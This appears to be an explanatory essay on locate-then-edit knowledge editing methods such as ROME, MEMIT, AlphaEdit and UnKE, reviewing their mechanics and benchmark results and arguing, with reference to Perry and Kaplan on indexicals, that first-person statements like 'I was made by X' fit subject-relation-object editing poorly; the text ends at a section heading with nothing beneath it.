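# Why subject-relation-object editing fits first-person and persona descriptions poorly

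## How locate-and-edit methods change a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. An ordinary model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will continue with "Seattle". An editing method can alter some of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that it answers "Paris" instead, even when the question is worded differently. A developer might also want to edit a statement such as "I was made by X", where X is a company. This is harder because these methods tie a fact to the words that name its subject, and "I" refers to whoever is speaking, while "Space Needle" names the same tower in every text. The edit should not affect how the model handles the many other sentences in which "I" refers to a different speaker.

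Locate-and-edit methods write a fact as a subject-relation-object triple, (s, r, o), such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o\*. Researchers call the approach "locate-then-edit" because it finds the weights that seem to hold the fact, then rewrites them directly. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are the best-known examples, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still counts the approach as a major paradigm for knowledge editing. The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on text that contains the new fact.

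### Inside the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It represents each token by a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the case of GPT-2 XL, the model in the earliest of these experiments. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2 XL has 48), and each layer adds two contributions to the vector at every position:

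$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each layer only adds to this vector, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream.

In GPT-type models, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. At the token "Needle", the model can use "The Space" and any text before it, but not "is located in", which comes afterwards. The vector at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to give the tower's city, height or architect.

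The MLP works on one position at a time and has two matrices. One expands the incoming vector (to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), a simple non-linear function then acts on each number, and an output matrix brings the result back to the original size. Locate-then-edit methods change only this output matrix, $W$. The vector that enters it at the last token of the subject's name is the key, $k$, and what comes out is the value, $v = Wk$. The key serves as the address of a fact and the value as its content. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are a different thing.)

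### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out to find which of these many vectors carry a fact to the output. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run the model completes the sentence normally and the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, at three times the normal spread of such vectors, so that "Space Needle" becomes more or less illegible. The last run starts from the same noisy input, but the researchers put one internal vector back to its clean value and let the computation carry on from there. If the right answer comes back, that vector matters. The measure is the indirect effect, the gain in the probability of the correct object $o$:

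$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

They did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Two places stood out when they restored single vectors. One was the end of the prompt in the top layers, which was expected because the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

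To separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of each in runs of ten layers. At the last subject token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They then repeated the experiment with the MLPs at that position frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now did almost nothing, while restoring one in the higher layers worked nearly as well as before, as one would expect if recalling the fact requires the MLPs in between.

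From this they inferred that early layers gather the subject's name into one vector at its last token, and that MLPs in the middle layers add to that vector what the model has stored about the subject. Attention in the higher layers would then carry the result to the end of the prompt. They presented this as a hypothesis, and their own traces include exceptions. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" had little effect.

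The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-2. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studied a model with no attention and no MLPs, and swapped one subject for another (Pelé for Michael Jordan, for example) instead of adding noise. Over 400 facts, it again found a strong effect in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the pattern in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two models that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right. In those two, the layers where editing worked best did not quite match the layers that tracing identified.

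### A ROME edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their hypothesis that if a middle MLP holds a fact, rewriting that MLP should change it. They treated the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys the model has stored and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then $W$ is the best available solution of $WK \approx V$. Editing a fact means inserting one new pair, $(k_*, v_*)$, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible.

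Computing the key comes first. The vector at "Needle" depends somewhat on whatever text stands before the name, and a key from one particular context might not match the key in another. ROME therefore puts a number of short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$, records the key each time, and takes the mean:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

For this prefix averaging, the main text of the ROME paper gives $N$ as 50, with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The exact choice of prefixes seems to matter little. Removing them lowered the overall score on the paper's benchmark from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding much longer ones gave 89.3.

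ROME then uses gradient descent to search for the value, a vector $v_*$ that would make the model output the new object if the MLP returned it at the last subject token. The search minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of "Paris" after the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", averaged over the random prefixes. The second penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

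The penalty does not always work. After a ROME edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift".

With both vectors in hand, the change to the weights is one line of algebra:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

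$W$ is the old output matrix and $W'$ the new one. $v_* - Wk_*$ is what the matrix should return for the Space Needle minus what it returns now. $C = KK^T$ summarises which directions are common among the model's existing keys. Nobody can list all those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 of them, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles. They sampled from all tokens, not only the names of subjects. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and the superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The product of a column and a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

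Multiply $W'$ by $k_*$ and the fraction collapses, leaving exactly $v_*$. The edit is therefore exact at its own address. What happens at some other key $k$ follows from the same substitution: the output there shifts by the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

We can call this the overlap ratio, the fraction of the edit that another key also receives. For example, if keys are two-dimensional, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, then a key at $(0, 1)$ receives none of the change, while a key at $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of it. Weighting by $C^{-1}$ helps in practice because it gives less weight to directions that many keys share and more to those that distinguish this subject.

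The relation, "located in", affects only the search for $v_*$, not the key. The matrix then returns $v_*$ whenever it receives the Space Needle's key, whatever the sentence is about. The method depends on later layers extracting the city from that vector only when the prompt calls for a location. An edit also works in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" has a different subject, so changing it requires a separate edit.

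### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its authors offered it as an instrument for studying how models store knowledge, with no claim that it was a practical editor. The practical version came later the same year, when Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT. It finds one change $\Delta$ to the output matrix for a whole batch of facts:

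$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, averaged over prefixes, and the columns of $M_1$ are the outputs wanted for those keys. $W_0$ is the matrix before editing, so each column of $R$ is the difference between the wanted output and the current output for one fact. ROME would have corrected these differences one at a time. $C_0$ plays the same role as $C$ but is multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (typically 15,000), which sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

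For a single new fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator. The output therefore falls somewhat short of the target, and the gap grows with $\lambda$. Each MEMIT edit is thus less exact, but the overall disturbance is smaller.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the target vector for the last subject token after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys at each layer because every edit changes the input to later layers. A batch must not contain contradictions, such as two different sports for Michael Jordan. It can contain several compatible facts about one subject, but these share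 a key and require different values, a problem known as key collision.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a projection that removes from the update every component that would change the output for a large sample of existing keys. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are variants of one objective, which weighs the error on new facts against the error on old ones. ROME puts unlimited weight on the new facts, AlphaEdit puts it on the old ones, and MEMIT falls in between. Because all three use the same kind of key, a first-person subject for which the key fails in one method will probably cause the same failure in the others.

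### Scoring an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit on three counts.

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new object to the old one on the prompt that the edit used.
- Paraphrase generalisation is the same share on rewordings of that prompt.
- Specificity concerns neighbours, meaning other subjects that had the same object under the same relation. If the Space Needle has moved to Paris, other Seattle buildings should still be in Seattle, and specificity is the share of such cases in which the model still prefers the old answer.

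Meng and colleagues made a benchmark for this in the ROME paper, CounterFact, with 21,919 deliberately false statements, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours. The statements are false so that the model cannot have learned them already. These are the 2022 results, in per cent:

| Model and edit | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
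| GPT-2 XL, ROME, single edits | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits in a batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

These scores were striking at the time. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL also reached 100% efficacy, but specificity dropped to 40.4% because the model gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine but still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field. ROME did not scale to many edits. Its scores had begun to slip by 32 successive edits and were at chance level by 10,000.

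CounterFact's original test is lenient because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. Newer work often uses stricter tests. Liu and colleagues count an edit as a success only if the target is the model's most probable output, and Park and Jo score the text the model generates, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

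Liu and colleagues report that applying edits one after another is still fragile. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 successive edits, and the model lost its general language ability, while batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. They propose an update rule that, under certain conditions, gives the batch solution after each edit. With this rule, MEMIT on Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, although it got only about half of the paraphrases right throughout. Changing what a model states about its name and maker takes only a handful of edits, so this kind of collapse is unlikely to be the obstacle there.

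Every subject in the CounterFact benchmark is an entity with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, such as a person, place or product. None of its edits concerns the speaker of the sentence, so high scores on it are no evidence that a method can edit statements about "I".

### Chat models and the assistant persona

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J continue whatever text they receive. Current chat models have also been through post-training, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as teaching the model to play one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. Post-training can include fine-tuning on selected conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting character is called the assistant persona, and the model answers as it by default. The model can still play other characters.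 Lu and colleagues prompted three models to take on 275 different roles, and concluded that post-training ties a model to the assistant only loosely. A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens. Special tokens, arranged according to a chat template, mark which parts are the system's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The word "I" is the same token in a user's message and in an assistant's reply, so only these markers and the other earlier tokens distinguish the two uses.

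## What these methods assume about the subject

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all compute a fact's address from the words that name its subject. That works only if those words behave in certain ways, which come down to five premises:

1. The sentence has an identifiable subject, a run of tokens that an editor can point to.
2. Those tokens pick out the same entity in every context.
3. The model retrieves the entity's attributes at those tokens.
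4. The key at the last subject token is distinct from other keys.
5. The fact is a short object that completes a prompt.

It makes sense to test each assumption first on ordinary entities such as towers, footballers and companies, which are the easy cases. If an assumption fails even for a footballer, its failure for "I" has little to do with pronouns.

### An identifiable subject

A triple identifies the subject, such as "Space Needle", so the editing method can apply its change at "Needle". *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME and MEMIT without that information by applying the edit at the last token of the whole question instead. On KEBench, a benchmark of questions about structured facts, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's fell from 74.8% to 37.6% and from 64.3% to 27.1%.

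The mechanism may explain why accuracy fell more on paraphrases. The vector at the end of a question depends on everything before it, so rewording the question changes the key. The key at "Needle" barely changes as long as the question contains the name. This explanation is an inference, since Deng and colleagues measured accuracy, not keys.

Not every edit needs a subject. Deng and colleagues wanted to edit long free-text answers, where the relevant information is spread over many entities and no single name is the obvious place to make the edit. Their method, UnKE, doesn't use a subject and instead edits at the last token of the question, the only position that can draw on the whole question.

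An UnKE edit has two stages. The first takes the vector at the last question token after layer 7 and uses gradient descent to find a replacement, $h^*$, from which the later layers will produce the wanted answer. The second trains layer 7 itself, including its attention, to output that replacement. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\sum_{t}\lVert f(t)-h_t\rVert^2+\sum_{j<n}\lVert f(q_j)-h_{q_j}\rVert^2+\lVert f(q_n)-h^*\rVert^2$$

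Here $f$ is the output of layer 7 during training, $h_t$ and $h_{q_j}$ are its outputs before the edit, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the tokens of the question. The first sum runs over tokens $t$ from a sample of ordinary text and keeps their vectors where they were. The second sum does the same for the earlier tokens of the question, and the last term inserts the new vector. Without the second sum, the similarity between the model's answers and the target answers dropped from 99.6 to 21.2 on a 100-point scale.

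On KEBench, UnKE reached 94.3% on original questions and 86.4% on paraphrases, better than ROME with the subject located. UnKE did somewhat more damage to unrelated facts. Its accuracy was 90.4% on those about the edit's subject, compared with 96.8% for ROME, and 68.8% on those about the edit's object, compared with 76.8%. An editor that retrains a whole layer can therefore work without the marked subject that ROME and its relatives require.

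### The same entity in every context

Prefix averaging treats the text before the name as noise. This is reasonable for the Space Needle but less so for "Michael Jordan", the name of both a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. Averaging over random prefixes would presumably give one key for both men, so an edit about the player's sport could also change what the model says about the scientist. Most names in the benchmarks usually refer to one person or thing, so the problem rarely shows up there. It is the normal case for "I", because every speaker uses the word to refer to themselves.

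The reverse problem, in which one entity has several descriptions, is easy to produce. In GPT-2, a ROME edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave the new answer when the prompt contained her name, but still answered French when the prompt identified her through one of her films. Another edit changed what cheese is made from. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar, feta or gouda. These results come from a few hand-written prompts and vary with the wording, so they can't give a failure rate. They are consistent with how the edit works, since it acts on keys that resemble the edited key, whether or not the words refer to the same thing.

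The standard scores would not detect this, because the paraphrase test on CounterFact always preserves the exact wording of the subject, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* ROME's high score for paraphrase generalisation therefore covers rewordings of the relation, such as "is situated in" for "is located in", but not of the subject, such as "the founder of Amazon" for "Jeff Bezos".

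### Attributes retrieved at the name

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) extended the hypothesis that Meng and colleagues drew from causal tracing. After the MLPs enrich the subject's vector with many attributes, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt, and attention in later layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

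Two of their measurements bear on the premise. When they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, before much enrichment had happened, the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute fell by up to 50%. They also converted the enriched subject vector into a ranking of words. The right attribute came about 1,000th on average, whereas it came first in the output of attention, so attention was not just copying the vector's top-ranked word. The subject's vector evidently holds much information about the entity, and a later step has to select the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

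Other work finds that part of the answer never passes through the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and combine information from earlier positions. Because the residual stream is a running total, one can estimate how much each head adds to the score of a given word, and how much of that comes from the subject tokens or from the relation tokens. (The scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities at the end.)

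Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject tokens is more than ten times its contribution from the relation tokens. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie in between. The MLPs at the last position also contribute, so the score of an answer $o$ is roughly

$$\text{logit}(o)\approx S(o)+R(o)+X(o)+M(o)$$

with one term each for subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and those MLPs.

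Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever relation the prompt contains. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". When the answer should be a country, relation heads raise the scores of many countries, mostly the same ones for every subject. Suppose, for example, that the subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". Italy ends up with 4 and the other two with 2, although neither group of heads scored Italy above its other candidate. The study used a small set of hand-written prompts that the model could already answer, with brief checks in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

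This split causes little trouble when editing a tower's location, because the relation heads favour cities in general and the edited subject vector only has to determine which city. But an edit at the subject doesn't directly change what the relation tokens contribute. If that contribution already favoured one particular answer, the edit would have to outweigh it.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation tokens instead of the subject, restoring MLP and attention outputs one position at a time. The average effect at the last relation token was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, and no other position exceeded 0.06. The last relation token also had the largest effect in Llama-2, but it was only 0.06.

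On its own, this is weak evidence about storage. The last relation token in their prompts is also the last token overall, where the model produces its answer, so restoring activity there should help wherever the fact comes from. A second measurement gives stronger evidence. For each relation, they collected 200 fitting attributes from Wikidata and measured what share of the 50 highest-ranked words in the last token's vector were among them. In GPT-2 XL, that share rose until about layer 36 of 48, and switching off the MLPs at that position reduced it much more than switching off attention. Candidate answers thus accumulate at the end of the prompt as well as at the subject.

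Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, compared editing the entity with editing the relation. When they used ROME to edit the relation in GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded in 99.99% of tests from the relation side but only 27.9% from the entity side. When they edited the entity, the edit succeeded in 99.9% of tests from the entity side and 96.1% from the relation side, but only 74.5% on reworded relation prompts. They conclude that models represent entities and relations separately. The results also support the usual practice of editing at the entity, because those edits carry over much better than edits at the relation.

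#### Tracing and editing

One might expect edits to work best where causal tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible gain in probability each edit achieved for the new object:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*)-p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1-p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

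The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The weak link between tracing results and edit success also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for other editing methods and in GPT-2 XL. So it does not seem to be only because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also designed a variant of editing to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise on the subject, but tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variance in its success. They suggest that many layers could hold a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what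 the others have added. Deng and colleagues similarly found that MEMIT's success hardly depended on which block of five layers they edited.

This undermines tracing as a guide to the right layer, but it casts much less doubt on the choice of token. Hase and colleagues note that ROME still works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere. Someone who traced a new kind of statement, such as "I was made by X", to a particular layer would still have to edit that layer and test the result to know whether the edit works.

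### A distinct key

ROME can edit one entity without changing another only if their keys differ. The keys for most entities in CounterFact seem to differ enough, since ROME edits barely lowered specificity in GPT-2 XL. The cheddar and gouda cases show that this separation is less reliable for words with closely related meanings.

Different facts about one entity are harder to keep apart, because these methods give them the same key. Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows*, added a test for this to CounterFact. After editing one fact about a subject, they prompted the model about an unrelated fact and checked whether it still ranked that fact's original answer above the newly inserted object. They chose facts on which the unedited models scored 100%. After ROME edits, the score was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2. In one case, they edited GPT-2 XL to make Lionel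 Messi a native speaker of Chinese, and the model's output then described him as playing for Shanghai Shenhua.

Deng and colleagues report 96.8% for ROME on unrelated facts about the subject, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. One benchmark uses questions and the other uses sentences to complete, which may account for some of the gap. It is therefore uncertain how often an edit changes other facts about the same entity, but this clearly can happen on a large scale.

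RETS, the method Liu and colleagues propose, instead writes the edit at the last relation token, in a later layer (the 36th in GPT-2 XL). The key there depends on the relation as well as the subject, so the edit is less likely to change other facts about Messi. However, it may change the same kind of fact about other people, because their prompts end in the same words. RETS adds a constraint that protects a sample of these people.

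| GPT-2 XL, per cent | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

All three had 100% efficacy. A key can identify the entity or depend more on the relation, but judging by these figures, neither choice isolates a single fact.

### A short object

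ROME's search for a value requires a target string, which in CounterFact is a word or a short name. "Paris" suits the method because the vector at the subject only has to make one continuation likely. For a longer answer, the same vector must influence every word from that one position.

Deng and colleagues built UnKEBench, a benchmark of long answers, and tried several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured how closely the model's answer matched the target in meaning and wording, and how many factual sub-questions about the passage the model could then answer. LoRA, in the table below, is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. For the last row, they left the weights unchanged and put the passage in the prompt.

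| Method | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in wording | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76.5 | 45.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 75.9 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 85.1 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 |
| Passage in the prompt | 86.8 | 39.4 | 94.6 |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model's answers keep the gist but lose much of the content. Three human judges also found ROME's answers less correct, rating them 3.39 out of 5 compared with 4.78 for UnKE, on 36 answers per method. After editing with UnKE, the model reproduced the passages almost word for word but could answer fewer than half of the sub-questions. The edit seems to have taught the model to recite the text more than to use the facts in it. Deng and colleagues regard putting the passage in the prompt as akin to cheating, since it changes nothing inside the model, but the resulting score of 94.6 shows what the model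 can do with the same information when it has the text to read.

All these cases have a correct answer to aim at, whether one word or a paragraph, but a trait such as patience does not.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested the main methods on newer models under stricter conditions. They had each edited model write out its answer and another language model judge whether the meaning was right. One of their measures, portability, covers whether an edit carries over where it should, including to other names for the subject, causal consequences and reversed relations.

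Scores were well below the near-perfect ones reported in earlier papers. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a single ROME edit produced the right answer in 36% of cases and a single AlphaEdit edit in 43%. After a long sequence of edits, ROME scored 1% and AlphaEdit 46%. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 69.5% after sequential edits and 55.5% on paraphrases, but its portability was only 8.6%. Portability combines several skills, so we can't tell from this score how much of the trouble comes from alternative names.

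Its locality score on that model, for questions unrelated to the edits, was 8.4%. Ren and colleagues define locality as keeping the original model's answer, so an unedited model should score 100%, but their table gives the unedited reasoning model only 15.5%. The score apparently reflects whether the answer was correct in the first place, so only the drop from 15.5% to 8.4% counts against the method.

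They also offer an explanation for side effects. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose an edit shifts the vectors by $c_k$ along direction $k$. Ren and colleagues compare this with the usual variation in that direction over $n$ samples:

$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\lvert c_k\rvert}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for the direction, a measure of how much the vectors vary along it. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was more than 100 million times the smallest. A shift that would be negligible in the first direction is enormous in the last, relative to what is normal there. Even when two keys hardly overlap, then, the little that leaks from one to the other could matter.

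It is less clear whether this matters, because a direction with little variation may have little influence on the output. Larger relative shifts went with less reliable edits for MEMIT and ROME (rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20 and not significant. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

The paper's main claim, that editing weights consistently damages core abilities, is somewhat stronger than its results support. ROME lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics by an average of 2.74 points after 10 edits and removed nearly all of its ability after 100. AlphaEdit caused hardly any loss even after 100. For someone who wants to change two or three facts, the more serious finding is that single edits often fail. In some cases the edited reasoning model had the new answer available but returned to the old one in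 its chain of reasoning. Edits to facts about events, which involve several entities and attributes at once, were even less successful.

SCR gave the best results. It retrieves the relevant fact from an outside store and adds it to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. On the reasoning model it was right 85% of the time after single edits and 90% after sequential ones. Unlike weight editing, retrieval slows each answer. Ren and colleagues allow that weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions.

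### Which premises hold

For ordinary entities, the evidence supports the following verdicts.

| Premise | Verdict | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence has an identifiable subject | Holds for triples | Long passages about many entities |
| The subject picks out the same entity in every context | Partly holds | Shared names; the edit also misses other descriptions of the entity |
| The model retrieves attributes at the subject | Partly holds | Relation tokens and MLPs at the last position supply part of the answer |
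| The key is distinct | Holds between most entities | Fails between facts about one entity, which share a key |
| The fact is a short object | Holds for triples | Fails for paragraphs and events |

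## Why "I" and "you" do not work as fixed subjects

The word "I" refers to someone new whenever the speaker changes, whereas a name such as "Michael Jordan" only occasionally refers to more than one person. "I", "you", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose referents depend on who says them, to whom, when or where. Philosophers worked out in the 1970s why statements containing indexicals are hard to treat as plain facts, and the same difficulty arises when an editor tries to write such a statement as a subject-relation-object triple.

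### A rule where the triple needs a referent

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several trips around the counter, Perry realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped following the trail because he came to believe something new, which he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

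No description of John Perry that replaces "I" explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the pronoun back. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could have truthfully said "he is making a mess" and pushed his cart faster. But "I am making a mess" is neither true nor false by itself, since any other shopper who said it would have been wrong. Perry therefore separates the state a believer is in from what he believes. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will check their own cart, but each believes something about a different person.

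Perry still defends the existence of essential indexicals in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The case against using "I" as a subject for editing needs only a weaker claim, that the referent of "I" varies with the context. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, calls this obvious and builds a theory on it. He distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence is what someone says by using it on a particular occasion. Its character is the rule that determines the content in each context:

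$$\text{character}: \text{contexts} \rightarrow \text{contents}$$

The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another says it tomorrow, the sentence has the same character but different contents. In Kaplan's scheme, an expression without indexicals has the same content in every context.

"I" refers to the speaker regardless of her intentions and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether or not she points at herself. "You" refers to the addressee, so the two words swap referents when the speakers take turns, as Perry (1997) illustrates in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*. In a chat, the user's "you" and the model's "I" both refer to the model, while the user's "I" and the model's "you" both refer to the user. Standing instructions that begin "You are a helpful assistant" add a third writer, whose "you"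 also refers to the model.

The triple (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) is true or false as it stands, but the truth of (I, made by, X) depends on who is speaking. The format calls for an entity as the subject, and "I" is a rule that picks out whoever is speaking. An editor could get a proper triple by replacing "I" with the model's name, but the model would still have to connect that name with itself, which is the same problem Perry found with "John Perry" and "I". The other option is to keep the word "I" and compute a key from it, as if it were a name.

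### What prefix averaging removes

ROME and MEMIT can take "I" as a subject because the code needs only a string of tokens, but problems arise when they compute the key.

1. The key at the last subject token depends partly on the text before it. Meng and colleagues give this as their reason for averaging over random prefixes.
2. For a name, the earlier text rarely affects which entity the name refers to. Averaging therefore keeps most of what identifies the entity.
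3. For "I", the word itself does not identify the speaker. The context has to do that, for instance through a marker in the chat template that opens the assistant's reply, or words such as "The clockmaker said" in a story.
4. Random prefixes do not consistently indicate any one speaker.
5. The mean therefore keeps what the uses of "I" have in common and cancels most of what distinguishes one speaker from another.

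The averaged key therefore represents the word "I", not the model. This is an inference from the procedure, and no published study appears to have tested it by applying a ROME-type edit to a first-person statement.

The small drop in ROME's score without prefixes supports the second step. Meng and colleagues wanted a key that "accounts for the different contexts in which s could appear", where s is the subject. The Space Needle is the same tower in a travel guide, a news report or a novel, but "I" can refer to any speaker in the model's training data.

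The fourth step depends on where the prefixes come from. ROME has the model generate them. MEMIT's prefixes begin with one of a few common words, and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi et al., 2025) lists "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You" as examples. A prefix that starts with "I" may well introduce a speaker, but only by chance, and the speaker will differ each time. The cancellation in the fifth step may also be imperfect. If most of the generated text sounds like a narrator or a blogger, the mean will keep some traits of that typical speaker, which doesn't help someone who wants to edit the assistant.

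The search for the value has the same problem. It looks for a vector that makes X the likely continuation of "I was made by" across the random prefixes, so it rewards the new answer no matter who is speaking. The penalty against essence drift also needs changing. ROME builds its test prompt by putting "is a" after the subject, which works for the Space Needle but produces "I is a" here. The grammar is easy to correct, but it is harder to say what the penalty should preserve after "I am a", since the right continuation is "language model" for one speaker and "nurse" for another.

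One remedy is to replace the random prefixes with conversations in which the assistant is about to speak. The mean key would then retain whatever the model's own uses of "I" have in common, including any trace of the speaker. This would be enough only if the keys differ sufficiently between speakers.

### How far the edit would spread

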